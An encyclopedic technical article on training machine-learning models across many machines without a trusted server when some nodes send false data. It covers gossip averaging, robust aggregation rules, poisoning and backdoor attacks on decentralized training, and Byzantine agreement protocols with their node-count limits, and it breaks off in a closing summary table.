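# Byzantine robustness in decentralized, peer-to-peer and asynchronous learning

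## Training without a central server

Byzantine-robust decentralized learning is the study of how to train one model on many machines without a central server they all trust, when some of the machines may send false data. The machines may be processors in a data centre, hospital computers, connected cars or volunteers' home computers. Some send false data because of faulty hardware or corrupted files, and others because their owner wants the training to fail or the model to misbehave. The name comes from a parable that Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease published in 1982. The generals of a Byzantine army must agree by messenger whether to attack a city, while traitors among them tell some generals to attack and others to retreat.

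Each participating machine is called a node, or in some papers a worker, client or peer. Of the n nodes, f are Byzantine, meaning they may send anything. The other h = n − f are honest and follow the protocol.

### Three ways to share gradient descent

Training adjusts a model's parameters, a long list of numbers written as a single vector x, to lower the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answers are on the training data. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). A machine draws a small random batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss on that batch (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), moves x a short step the opposite way, and repeats with a new batch. Each gradient is a noisy estimate because the batch is only a sample. Averaging the estimates of many machines reduces the noise, which is the basic reason for sharing the work.

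Most systems share it in a star, with a server in the middle. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, describe the star as a series of rounds. In round t the server sends the current parameters xₜ to every worker, worker i replies with a gradient estimate Vᵢ, and the server computes

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γ F(V₁, …, Vₙ),

where γ is the step length and F is the rule that combines the replies, normally the plain average. Federated learning is this same star for data that must stay where they are. González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025), in *ByzFL*, give hospitals and financial institutions as typical clients: each trains on its own records and sends only the resulting model update to a trusted server.

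In gossip training, every node keeps its own copy of the model and exchanges messages only with its direct neighbours in a network, so there is no central server. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017) analysed one version in *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?* Each node computes a gradient at its own copy, waits until all nodes have done the same, averages its copy with those of its neighbours, and then applies the gradient. Their motive was speed rather than security, since a server has to exchange messages with all n workers in each round, while a node on a ring exchanges them with only two. They proved that after enough rounds gossip converges at the same rate as training with a central server. In experiments with up to 112 graphics processors, gossip ran up to ten times faster on slow networks.

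Both star and gossip networks can train asynchronously, without rounds. Each node fetches the current copy of the model, computes a gradient and sends it, and the receiver applies it on arrival. Fast machines no longer wait for slow ones, but the model is updated after a node fetches it and before its gradient arrives. The number of these updates is the gradient's staleness. Lian and colleagues survey earlier proofs that an asynchronous star keeps its full speedup as long as staleness stays below some bound.

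### Gossip averaging in numbers

Write Wᵢⱼ for the mixing weight that node i gives to node j's model. It is zero if the two share no link. A node's weights, including the one it gives itself, add up to 1, and Wᵢⱼ = Wⱼᵢ. One gossip step is then

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t).

Suppose four nodes A, B, C and D form a ring and hold the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9. At each step, every node averages its own number with those of its two neighbours, giving each a weight of 1/3. After one step A holds (0 + 3 + 9)/3 = 4, and B, C and D hold 3, 6 and 5. The mean is still 4.5, because symmetric weights preserve it, but the disagreement, meaning the sum of squared distances from the mean, has dropped from 45 to 5. If the link between D and A is removed, the ring becomes a chain, and the two end nodes each raise the weight on their own number to 2/3. One step from the same start then gives 1, 3, 6 and 8, and the disagreement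 drops only to 29.

The spectral gap measures this difference. *Decentralized Stochastic Optimization and Gossip Algorithms with Compressed Communication* (Koloskova, Stich and Jaggi, 2019) defines it as 1 − |λ₂|, where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the matrix of mixing weights. The paper shows that t gossip steps leave at most (1 − gap)²ᵗ of the initial disagreement. For the four-node ring the gap is 2/3, so each step leaves at most a ninth of the disagreement, and the drop from 45 to 5 matches this bound exactly.

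A second measure looks at the links directly. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, write the gossip step as a correction,

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) − η Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)),

so that a node moves towards each neighbour by a fraction of their difference. With every link weight w at 1 and η at 1/3, this reproduces the ring and the chain above. The matrix behind this form is the network's Laplacian, which has each node's total link weight on the diagonal and minus the link weight wherever two nodes share a link. Its second-smallest eigenvalue is the algebraic connectivity. It is zero for a network in two pieces and grows as links join the nodes more tightly.

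| Four nodes joined as | Links | Algebraic connectivity | Spectral gap | Disagreement after one step (45 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate pairs | 2 | 0 | 0 | 36, and never lower |
| Chain | 3 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 29 |
| Ring | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 5 |
| Complete network | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

(The weights follow a common recipe: a link gets weight 1/(1 + k), where k is the larger of its two ends' numbers of links, and each node keeps the remainder for itself.)

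The spectral gap depends on the number of nodes, n, as well as the shape of the network. According to Koloskova and colleagues, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n² for a ring and 1/n for a two-dimensional grid with wrapped edges. It stays constant for a complete network, but each node then needs n − 1 links. Values are not always comparable across papers, because Gaucher and colleagues use "spectral gap" for the smallest non-zero Laplacian eigenvalue divided by the largest, which is 0.5 for the four-node ring instead of 0.67.

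### The threat model

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) sets out the assumptions that most of the field shares. Byzantine nodes may deviate from the protocol in any way. They collude, and they know the whole system, including the algorithm and every honest node's data and model. They cannot alter an honest node's internal state or tamper with messages between two linked honest nodes. Honest nodes do not know which of their neighbours are Byzantine.

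An all-knowing attacker is rarely realistic. Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso (2023) observe in *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?* that a participant in a typical deployment sees only what its neighbours send, although many gossip protocols let nodes choose their neighbours, so an attacker could connect to everyone. Assuming an all-knowing attacker is still useful in proofs, because the resulting guarantee also covers weaker attackers. However, an attack that needs full knowledge may not work on a real network.

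In a gossip network, the number of Byzantine nodes, f, is a poor measure of the threat, which also depends on how the honest nodes are connected and how much weight they give to Byzantine neighbours. The honest subgraph, which is the network left after deleting the Byzantine nodes and their links, must be connected. If B is Byzantine in the chain A–B–C–D, node A has no reliable path to C or D, and no algorithm can train on the data of all three. If D is Byzantine in the ring A–B–C–D–A, the chain A–B–C survives, but its spectral gap is 1/3, compared with 2/3 for the full ring. The Byzantine weight b is the largest total mixing weight that any honest node gives to Byzantine neighbours. In the same ring, A and C each give D a weight of 1/3 and B gives it none, so b = 1/3. One Byzantine node with heavily weighted links to every other node can do more damage than many with lightly weighted links,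 and He and colleagues go so far as to call the overall fraction of Byzantine nodes irrelevant in this setting.

### How one neighbour dictates an average

Suppose an honest node averages four values with equal weights. Three are the honest values 1, 2 and 3, and the fourth comes from an attacker who wants the result to be −50. The attacker sends −206, because (1 + 2 + 3 − 206)/4 = −50. For unequal weights, Raynal and colleagues give a general formula in which the attacker subtracts the weighted sum of the honest values from the target and divides the result by the weight given to its own value. By doing this for every parameter, the attacker can replace the victim's whole model with one of its choice.

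Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single Byzantine worker can make any rule that adds up its inputs with fixed non-zero weights return any vector the worker chooses. A small weight doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can send a larger value. If 99 honest values average 2 and every input has a weight of 1/100, the attacker can bring the result to −50 by sending −5,198. The attacker doesn't need to know the honest values exactly. If it knows only that three honest values lie between 0 and 4, sending −206 still brings the average of all four values to within 1.5 of −50. In a gossip network, the victim then passes the result on to its own neighbours.

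A robust aggregation rule replaces the average with one that a minority of inputs cannot shift as far. The trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. The coordinate-wise median keeps the middle value of each coordinate. The geometric median is the point with the smallest sum of distances to all the input vectors. Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, scores each vector by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbors and returns the vector with the lowest score. MultiKrum averages several of the lowest-scoring vectors. *SpectralKrum* (2025) describes Bulyan as applying Krum repeatedly to select n − 2f vectors and then taking their trimmed mean. Centered clipping, from *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020), measures each vector's difference from a reference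 point and shortens any difference that exceeds a set length.

A trimmed mean with f = 1, applied to the values 1, 2, 3 and −206, drops −206 and 3 and returns 1.5. The mean of the honest values is 2, so the attacker has shifted the result by 0.5. Karimireddy and colleagues define robustness in terms of this kind of bounded error. Their definition allows the output to differ from the honest average by an amount that grows with the Byzantine fraction and the spread of the honest vectors. The guarantee holds only while the Byzantine fraction is below the rule's breakdown point.

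Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, derive a limit on how accurate any such rule can be. They divide the squared error by the variance of the honest vectors and take the worst case. A rule can keep this ratio finite only if n exceeds 2f, and no rule can bring it below f/(n − 2f), which is 1/8 for one Byzantine node in ten and 2 for four in ten. The possible error therefore grows with the spread of the honest vectors. When the nodes' data differ widely, a condition known as heterogeneity, honest gradients also differ, which makes false ones harder to detect.

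### What a trusted server supplies for free

Raynal and colleagues compared the star and the gossip network and concluded that gossip is always less robust, for any network and any aggregation rule. The comparison assumes that the star's server is honest and never fails. Blanchard and colleagues make the same assumption in a footnote, but many would-be participants doubt it. The conclusion is also limited to schemes in which nodes train separately and then average. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning*, argue that the deeper difference between the two settings is the training protocol, with separate aggregation in one and joint optimization in the other, and that robustness depends on the protocol as well as on which nodes are connected. For gossip SGD, the comparison is still a good account of what is lost without a server.

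With a central server, all clients share one model, so a Byzantine client that damages it harms everyone. In gossip learning, each node has its own model, and these models differ even in normal training, so an attacker can ruin one victim's model and leave the others largely unaffected. The attacker also has more influence over each victim. Raynal and colleagues put a client's influence at 1/n under a server that caps the size of updates, where n is the number of clients, and at one over the number of models averaged in gossip. On a ring of 100 nodes, that is about a third, compared with a hundredth under a server. They also tested eight honest nodes against one Byzantine node running an attack that pushes its neighbours' models apart. The models stayed closer together as links were added among the honest nodes, with the largest differences on the ring and the smallest on the complete network.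 But a complete network needs on the order of n² messages per round, compared with n for a central server.

The server also receives every update and can identify outliers, whereas a gossiping node can compare only the models of a few neighbours. On a ring, a node with two Byzantine neighbours has one honest model out of three, its own, even if every other node is honest. *BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) tests the same backdoor attack with and without a server, on the task of recognising human activities from smartphone sensors. In the attack, 15% of the nodes train the model to give an answer the attacker has chosen whenever the input contains a hidden trigger. With a server, the defences MultiKrum, FLAME and SPP held the attack's success rate to between 0.16 and 0.21. Without one, the success rate was near 1 under SPP, while MultiKrum and FLAME let part of the attack through, more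 so in larger networks.

Bouchiha and colleagues attribute this to the small local sample and to a slower process. Each node checks its neighbours' updates against its own model, and as poisoned models spread, that model drifts towards them until the bad updates look normal. Part of the measured gap may come from the metric, since they measure the worst-hit honest node, whereas all nodes hold the same model when there is a server. A jump to nearly 1 is too large for that alone to explain.

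Removing the server also removes the guarantee that everyone gets the same message. In a star network, each client sends its update only to the server, which sends one model back to all. In a peer-to-peer network, a Byzantine node can send each neighbour something different, which is called equivocation. To isolate its effect, Raynal and colleagues used a complete network of nine nodes, in which the attacker's influence is 1/9, the same as under a server. The attacker sent each node a copy of that node's own model with 5% noise mixed in, and accuracy was lower than in a star under the matching attack. Even with robust aggregation rules, honest nodes that start from different sets of vectors may exclude different nodes and so compute different models, as *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) points out. One remedy, in *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*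 (2025), is to replace the server's aggregation step with an agreement protocol run by the nodes. In its classical form, without signatures, such a protocol works only if fewer than a third of the nodes are Byzantine.

A central server also sets a deadline for each round. In the model of Blanchard and colleagues, the server treats a worker's vector as zero if it fails to arrive in that round, which is safe only if honest workers always meet the deadline. Most theory of gossip, including that of Lian and colleagues and of He and colleagues, also assumes synchronous rounds. Without them, nodes cannot tell whether a silent node is slow or Byzantine. Waiting for every node then lets one attacker halt training, while proceeding early may exclude honest nodes. An attacker can also delay a gradient until the model has moved so far that the gradient points the wrong way. Staleness bounds for slow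 machines do not cover a sender that chooses its delay to do harm.

Finally, a server is a natural place to keep a small set of clean test data, which the defence FLTrust depends on. According to *PRoVeFL* (2026), the server in FLTrust weights each update by how well it aligns with a trusted reference. Bouchiha and colleagues left defences of this type out of their benchmark because nothing in a serverless network can do the server's job. A node can test its neighbours' models on its own data, but He and colleagues note that an earlier method that does this works only when all nodes draw their data from the same distribution. A hospital that treats mostly children might reject a model from an honest hospital that treats mostly the elderly. It could also accept a model with a backdoor, because the model performs well on ordinary records and the hospital has no example of the trigger to test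 it with.

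## Agreement among honest nodes when some nodes lie

Nodes could train without a server if they all agreed on the same list of gradients. Each would apply the same robust aggregation rule to the same inputs and take the same step, so the honest models would never drift apart. Exact agreement is impractical for large models, and no deterministic protocol can guarantee it in asynchronous networks. However, training can work with a weaker form of agreement. The results below assume a complete network, in which every node can send messages directly to every other. Incomplete networks must meet further conditions.

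### Exact agreement and the one-third limit

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) reduces agreement to a simpler task, in which a commander sends an order to n − 1 lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent. If each node takes a turn as commander and sends its own gradient as the order, all honest nodes end up with the same list of gradients.

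Three nodes cannot manage this if one of them may be Byzantine. Suppose lieutenant A hears "attack" from the commander, while lieutenant B tells A that the commander said "retreat". Either B is lying or the commander gave the two lieutenants different orders, and A cannot tell which because it sees the same messages in both cases. If B is lying, the commander is loyal and A must attack. A must therefore also attack when the commander is the liar. In that case B did hear "retreat" from the commander and, by the same reasoning, must retreat, so the two honest lieutenants do opposite things.

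The limit carries over to larger networks. If a protocol let 3f nodes reach agreement with f Byzantine nodes among them, three generals could each simulate f of those nodes. One traitor would then control only f simulated nodes, so the protocol would solve the three-general problem, which is impossible. Agreement among n nodes therefore needs n ≥ 3f + 1.

Having 3f + 1 nodes is also enough to tolerate f Byzantine ones. With four nodes, the commander sends a value to three lieutenants, each lieutenant passes on what it heard to the other two, and each takes the majority of its three values. If one lieutenant is Byzantine, the other two still each hold two correct copies of the commander's value, which form a majority. A Byzantine commander can send three different values, but all the lieutenants then hold the same three and reach the same result. For larger f, the relaying is recursive, with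 each lieutenant acting as commander for the value it received.

With digital signatures, a lieutenant can no longer misreport an order that the commander signed. Lamport and colleagues show that signed orders reach the loyal lieutenants intact however many traitors there are. But *SoK* (2026), Ghinea and Liu-Zhang's survey of approximate agreement, explains that combining everyone's inputs sensibly still requires an honest majority. If half the nodes hold 0 and half hold 1, a node with 0 cannot rule out that every node with 1 is Byzantine, and vice versa.

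Relaying quickly multiplies the traffic. With ten nodes and f = 3, one commander's value sets off 9 + 72 + 504 + 3,024 = 3,609 messages. A gradient for ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 23 million parameters, takes up 92 megabytes at four bytes per parameter. If all ten nodes each shared one gradient this way, they would move about 3.3 terabytes in a single training step, compared with 8.3 gigabytes if each node sent its gradient directly to the other nine. Other protocols send less data, but Ghinea and Liu-Zhang note that deterministic exact agreement needs f + 1 rounds, and that one protocol with close to the least possible traffic takes on the order of n log n rounds.

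In an asynchronous network, where messages can take arbitrarily long, no deterministic protocol can guarantee exact agreement. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), proved this even for nodes that never lie, need to agree on only one bit and face at most one crash. Their proof first shows that some starting state is undecided, meaning that either outcome is still possible. If every starting state had a fixed outcome, changing the inputs one node at a time would at some point flip the outcome from 0 to 1. But if the node whose input caused the flip stays silent, the others cannot tell the two states apart, so they must reach the same outcome in both. From any undecided state, the network can then deliver its pending messages in an order that leads to another undecided state, so the protocol may run forever. The theorem does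 not cover protocols that use randomness and finish with probability 1, or networks with some limit on delays.

### Approximate agreement

*Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, 1985) drops the requirement that outputs be identical. Each node starts with a number, and honest nodes must finish with numbers that are at most ε apart and within the range of the honest starting numbers.

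In each round of their synchronous algorithm, every node sends its number to all the others. Each node then discards the f smallest and f largest of the n numbers it holds, and averages the smallest remaining number with every f-th one after it. For f = 1, this is an ordinary trimmed mean. Suppose three honest nodes hold 0, 6 and 12, and a Byzantine node sends −100 to the first and 100 to the other two. The first node keeps 0 and 6 and moves to 3. The others keep 6 and 12 and move to 9. The range of the honest nodes' numbers has shrunk from 12 to 6. As long as n > 3f, this range at least halves in every round, whatever the Byzantine nodes send. After seven rounds, these three nodes are within 0.1 of one another.

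Approximate agreement still requires that fewer than one third of the nodes lie. Lamport and colleagues had already shown that if three generals could agree on a time of attack to within ten minutes, they could use 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat", and so solve the exact problem, which is impossible when one of the three is a traitor. But the number of rounds for approximate agreement depends on the desired precision rather than on f, and the method also works asynchronously.

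An asynchronous node cannot wait for all n messages, because Byzantine nodes may never send theirs, so it moves on after receiving n − f. The lists of two honest nodes can then differ in up to 2f entries: up to f because the two nodes missed different senders, and up to f more because Byzantine nodes sent them different values. To tolerate these differences, the asynchronous algorithm of Dolev and colleagues requires n > 5f.

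*Optimal Resilience Asynchronous Approximate Agreement* (Abraham, Amit and Dolev, 2005) gives an example with five nodes in which trimming fails. Two honest nodes hold 0, two hold 1, and the fifth node is Byzantine. The Byzantine node sends each honest node that node's own value, and each honest node proceeds after receiving four messages. A node with 0 may collect 0, 0, 0 and 1, which it trims to 0 and 0. A node with 1 may collect 0, 1, 1 and 1, which it trims to 1 and 1. The honest nodes then keep their original values, however many rounds they run.

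### Reliable broadcast and witnesses

Abraham and colleagues brought the requirement down to 3f + 1 with two additions. One is reliable broadcast, which stops a Byzantine node from getting different values accepted by different honest nodes. In their version:

1. The sender sends its value to every node.
2. A node echoes the first value it receives directly from the sender, meaning that it passes the value on to everyone. If it has not yet echoed anything for that sender, it also echoes a value that f + 1 nodes have sent it, since at least one of them must be honest.
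3. A node accepts a value once n − f different nodes have sent it that value.

Two honest nodes cannot accept different values. If one of them accepts 7, at least n − 2f honest nodes echoed 7, and n − 2f is at least f + 1. Honest nodes echo only once per sender, so at most n − f − 1 nodes can echo any other value, which is one fewer than the n − f needed to accept it.

One honest node may still accept a value that another never does. Suppose the Byzantine sender in a network of four gives 7 to B and C but 5 to A. B and C accept 7, while A, which has used its echo on 5, accepts nothing. Gabriel Bracha's 1987 protocol prevents this with another exchange. After receiving enough echoes, or f + 1 announcements from others, a node announces that it is ready. It accepts after 2f + 1 announcements. As Cambus and Melnyk (2023) state in *Centroid Approximation with Multidimensional Approximate Agreement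 Protocols*, this guarantees that eventually either all honest nodes accept the same message from a Byzantine sender or none accepts any.

Reliable broadcast alone lowers the requirement from 5f + 1 nodes to 4f + 1, so four nodes are still too few when one may be faulty. Suppose the four nodes broadcast 0, 0, 1 and 1, and each waits for three values. A node with 0 may accept 0, 0 and 1 and trim them to 0, while a node with 1 may accept 0, 1 and 1 and trim them to 1, so the two nodes still disagree.

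The other addition, the witness technique, makes nodes wait until their lists overlap more. Each node reports the first n − f values it accepted. It counts another node as a witness once it has accepted every value in that node's report, and it moves on only when it has n − f witnesses. Any two honest nodes then have at least f + 1 witnesses in common. At least one of these is honest, so both nodes hold the n − f values it reported. In the network of four, any two honest nodes now share three values. If one holds 0, 0 and 1 and the other holds all four values, they move to 0 and 0.5, which halves the gap.

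This takes on the order of n³ messages per round, compared with n² for a plain exchange. *Asynchronous Approximate Agreement with Quadratic Communication* (2024) reduces the number to the order of n² while still tolerating any f below n/3.

### Why the convex hull is out of reach

For vectors, the usual counterpart of "within the honest range" is "within the convex hull of the honest inputs", the smallest convex shape that contains them all. For three points in a plane, the hull is the filled triangle between them. A node can't identify the honest inputs, so it computes a safe area instead. It forms the hull of every set of n − f received vectors and keeps only the points that lie in all the hulls. At least one set is entirely honest, so the safe area lies inside the honest hull.

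The safe area can be empty. When f = 1, the hulls of three vectors in a plane are the sides of a triangle, and those of four vectors in three dimensions are the faces of a tetrahedron. In both cases, the hulls have no point in common. The same can happen with d + 1 vectors in d dimensions, so tolerating one Byzantine node takes at least d + 2 nodes. Vaidya and Garg (2013), in *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs*, proved the exact requirements. Synchronous agreement needs n ≥ max(3f + 1, (d + 1)f + 1), and asynchronous approximate agreement needs n ≥ (d + 2)f + 1.

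These numbers are reasonable for positions in space, where d is 3. For ResNet-50, tolerating one Byzantine node asynchronously would take 23,000,003 nodes.

Even with enough nodes, staying in the hull is a poor way to find the average. Cambus and Melnyk compare algorithms with the best possible guess. Any set of n − f vectors might be the honest one, so this guess is the centre of the smallest ball that contains the averages of all these sets. Any algorithm that guarantees an output in the hull has a worst-case error of at least 2d times the radius of that ball.

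### Averaging agreement

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)*, replace the hull with a condition on the average. Let honest node i start with vector xᵢ and finish with yᵢ. Write Δ for the diameter, meaning the largest distance between two honest vectors, and x̄ and ȳ for the honest averages. A deterministic protocol solves C-averaging agreement if, for every whole number N that the nodes choose,

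Δ(y) ≤ Δ(x) / 2ᴺ and ‖ȳ − x̄‖ ≤ C · Δ(x).

For randomized protocols, the squared versions of these bounds must hold in expectation. Raising N brings the honest vectors closer together but takes more rounds. The constant C limits how far Byzantine nodes can drag the average, and a larger N does not improve that limit. With N = 3 and C = 0.5, honest vectors that start at most 8 apart finish at most 1 apart, and their average moves by at most 4.

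The paper's main theorem is that this task is equivalent to learning. Let K measure heterogeneity as the largest distance between two honest nodes' true gradients at the same parameters. C-collaborative learning requires that, for any chosen δ > 0, honest models finish within δ of each other and the gradient of the average honest loss, taken at the average model, is at most (1 + δ)CK. Both bounds again apply to mean squares. The gradient would be zero if training had settled, so CK is the error that remains.

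To build a learning algorithm from averaging agreement, the nodes proceed as follows:

1. All honest nodes start from the same parameters, which they generate from a shared random seed.
2. At step t, each node computes a gradient on its own data. The nodes then run averaging agreement on the gradients, with N equal to log₂ t rounded up.
3. Each node updates its model with the gradient it obtained.
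4. The nodes run averaging agreement on the models themselves, with N = 1, which halves the spread between them.
5. After a set number of steps, the shared seed picks one step at random, and every node returns its model from that step.

The nodes must agree on their models because the gradients in step 3 still differ slightly from node to node. If these differences built up, one node's gradient could become meaningless for another node's model. The proof assumes smooth losses, bounded gradient noise and a known limit on the initial loss. Training takes on the order of 1/δ³ steps, so halving δ requires about eight times as many. When all nodes draw data from the same distribution, the nodes can skip agreement on the gradients, and the remaining error falls to δ regardless of C.

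The reverse construction uses a learning algorithm to solve averaging agreement. Node i gets the loss ‖θ − xᵢ‖², where θ is the model. The average loss then has gradient 2(θ − x̄), where x̄ is the honest average. The gradients of two nodes differ by twice the distance between their vectors, so K = 2Δ(x). A learning algorithm that keeps the gradient below (1 + δ)CK therefore finishes within (1 + δ)CΔ(x) of the honest average, as averaging agreement requires.

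Any limit on averaging agreement is therefore also a limit on learning. Suppose three asynchronous nodes attempt averaging agreement. A holds 0, B holds 1, and the network delays the messages between them. Byzantine node C sends 0 to A and 1 to B. Each honest node now sees two matching values. It must keep its value if all honest nodes share it, and it cannot rule that out, so A and B never get closer. The same reasoning rules out averaging agreement whenever n ≤ 3f. Signatures do not help, because A and B can compare C's messages only after they have decided.

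With more nodes, the same idea limits accuracy. If a node waits for q vectors, no asynchronous protocol can guarantee a C below (h + 2f − q)/h. Since q can be at most h, C is at least 2f/h. For ten nodes, one of them Byzantine, no asynchronous training method can guarantee an average gradient below 2/9 of K, however long it runs. In a synchronous network the limit is f/h, or 1/9 here.

### Minimum-diameter averaging

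El-Mhamdi and colleagues give two algorithms for averaging agreement. In minimum-diameter averaging (MDA), a node collects q vectors, searches every subset of q − f of them for the one with the smallest diameter, and averages the vectors in that subset. The node sends this average in the next round.

At most f of the q vectors are Byzantine, so some subset of q − f vectors is entirely honest and no wider than the honest diameter. The chosen subset is at least as tight, so any Byzantine vector in it must lie close to the honest ones. Suppose f = 1 and a node receives 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 from honest nodes. If the Byzantine node sends 50, the receiver discards it and gets the honest average, 2. If the Byzantine node sends 0 instead, the tightest subset is 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the receiver discards the honest 4 and the average drops to 1.2. The paper acknowledges that this kind of filtering can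 silence minorities with unusual data.

MDA requires n ≥ 6f + 1. When Byzantine nodes are rare, its C approaches 3f/h, which is one and a half times the lower limit. The diameter shrinks more slowly when n is close to the threshold, and later papers usually give the requirement as n > 7f, where the diameter shrinks by at least a fifth per round. A bigger obstacle is the number of subsets to check, which is about 96 million for a node that waits for 41 vectors when n = 49 and f = 8. In a faster variant, each node discards the f vectors farthest from its own and averages the rest. This requires n ≥ 7f + 1 and each node's own data to be trustworthy.

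### Reliable broadcast with a trimmed mean

The other algorithm, RB-TM, requires only n ≥ 3f + 1, which is optimal. In each round, every node sends its vector by reliable broadcast and uses the witness technique to wait until any two honest nodes share at least n − f vectors. The node then takes the trimmed mean of the vectors it holds. Computation grows linearly with the number of parameters.

The weakness comes from trimming each coordinate separately. If the three honest vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the Byzantine vector is (0, 0, 0), each coordinate has three zeros and a single 1. Trimming removes the 1, so a node that holds all four vectors gets (0, 0, 0). This result is outside the honest hull and leaves out every nonzero value from the honest nodes.

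The proven constant is C = 4f/√h. For ten nodes with one Byzantine, C is 1.33, compared with 0.69 for MDA and a lower limit of 0.22. If the Byzantine share stays fixed, C grows with the network, reaching 8.9 for 20 Byzantine nodes in 100. A constant above 1 is a weak guarantee, because if one honest node trained alone until its own gradient vanished, the average gradient at its model would be below K, and copying that model would therefore guarantee more. The nodes don't know whom to copy, however. These are also worst-case bounds, so actual performance may be much better.

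### Measured slowdowns

El-Mhamdi and colleagues compared the speed of both algorithms with that of plain averaging among all nodes. They measured speed as the number of updates per second on the fastest node. They used ten machines from one cluster, each with two Nvidia P100 graphics processors and two 10-gigabit network links, and set f = 1. The tasks were classifying handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) in batches of 100, with five models ranging from small networks to ResNet-50.

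On the ResNet models, the version of MDA for identically distributed data ran at most 1.7 times slower than plain averaging. The version that tolerates heterogeneous data had almost three times as large a slowdown. RB-TM was slightly more than ten times slower than plain averaging, and tolerating heterogeneity doubled its slowdown. Tolerating heterogeneity slows training because the nodes must also agree on gradients, which takes more rounds as training goes on. By the paper's formulas, step 1,000 with these ten nodes takes 16 rounds of exchange under MDA and 13 under RB-TM, and each RB-TM round also carries the traffic of reliable broadcast and witnesses. Small models slowed down more because plain averaging had left their network links partly idle.

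In a separate test with seven nodes, ResNet-18 had nearly the same learning curve on CIFAR-10 under the new algorithms as under plain averaging. These experiments measured how much the protection hampers training, not accuracy under attack, and the implementation was not optimized.

### Boxes around the geometric median

Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025) found in *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* that the obvious ways to agree on a geometric median can fail, even though using it instead of the average should make outliers less harmful. Agreement in the safe area and Krum can both finish arbitrarily far from the honest nodes' median, relative to the best achievable error. If nodes take the median of the subset with the smallest diameter, they may never converge.

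Their hyperbox algorithm restricts the choice with two axis-aligned boxes. A node that has received m vectors discards the m − (n − f) smallest and the m − (n − f) largest values in each coordinate. The remaining values span a box guaranteed to lie within the range of the honest vectors. The node also computes the geometric median of every subset of n − f vectors and draws the smallest box around these medians. It then moves to the midpoint of the boxes' overlap and repeats the process.

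The algorithm converges and tolerates any f below n/3. Its error is at most 2√d times the radius of the smallest ball around the candidate medians. For ResNet-50 that factor is about 9,600, so the theorem guarantees little for a model of that size. In experiments with ten nodes, one of them Byzantine, and data that differed between nodes, the algorithm still reached over 78% accuracy in every setting. The median-based methods withstood reversed gradients better than the mean-based ones.

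### Balls instead of hulls

The factor √d comes from working with coordinates, and two papers from September 2026 use balls instead. In *Faster Convergence of Multidimensional Approximate Agreement via Smallest Enclosing Balls*, Melnyk (2026) keeps the convex hull and has each node move to the centre of the smallest ball around its safe area. The radius of the smallest ball around the honest vectors shrinks by a factor of 0.707 per round, so it halves in two rounds. The best earlier method guaranteed a factor of 0.935 for the diameter, which takes eleven rounds to halve. The required number of nodes still grows with d, so the new method does not help with large models.

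Milentijević and Schmid (2026), in *Fast Multidimensional Approximate Agreement with Optimal Resilience Using Ball Validity*, drop the requirement that outputs lie in the convex hull of the honest inputs. Their condition, ball validity, requires outputs to lie within cR of the centre of the smallest ball containing all the honest inputs, where R is the ball's radius and c is a constant. Each node computes the smallest ball around every subset of at least n − f received vectors and looks for points that lie in all of these balls. With few nodes and many dimensions, there may be no such point. In a synchronous network, n > 3f guarantees that every three of the balls share a point, and the paper proves that enlarging each radius by a factor of √1.5, about 1.22, is then enough for all of them to share one.

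The synchronous algorithm therefore works with n > 3f in any number of dimensions, with c ≈ 2.45, and multiplies the radius by 0.87 each round. The asynchronous version needs n > 4f, has c ≈ 6.32, and multiplies the radius by 0.97 each round, so halving it can take 22 rounds. For MDA, c is 7 in the synchronous case and 11 in the asynchronous one.

Ball validity also limits the distance from the honest average, because that average lies in the same ball, and R is at most 0.71 times the honest diameter. C is therefore at most about 2.4 in the synchronous case and 5.2 in the asynchronous case, regardless of the number of nodes or parameters. This is better than RB-TM's 8.9 when 20 of 100 nodes are Byzantine, but worse than RB-TM when one in ten is, because the constant does not shrink when Byzantine nodes are rare. Like MDA, the method also has to consider every large subset.

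### The bounds by assumption

El-Mhamdi and colleagues state that synchronous versions of their algorithms need only 4f + 1 nodes for MDA and 2f + 1 for the trimmed mean. The 2f + 1 figure assumes signatures or some other way to expose contradictory messages. Without one, the three-generals argument and its one-third limit apply to averaging agreement too.

Nodes may also not know whether their network will deliver messages on time. Ghinea and Liu-Zhang report that, with signatures, approximate agreement on numbers can tolerate up to s Byzantine nodes if the network is synchronous and up to a if it is not, provided that n > 2s + a. Ten nodes could tolerate four Byzantine nodes in a synchronous network and one in an asynchronous network.

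| Goal | Network | Safeguard | Nodes needed | Where the number comes from | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | Synchronous | None | 3f + 1 | A node cannot tell which of two others lied | Lamport and colleagues |
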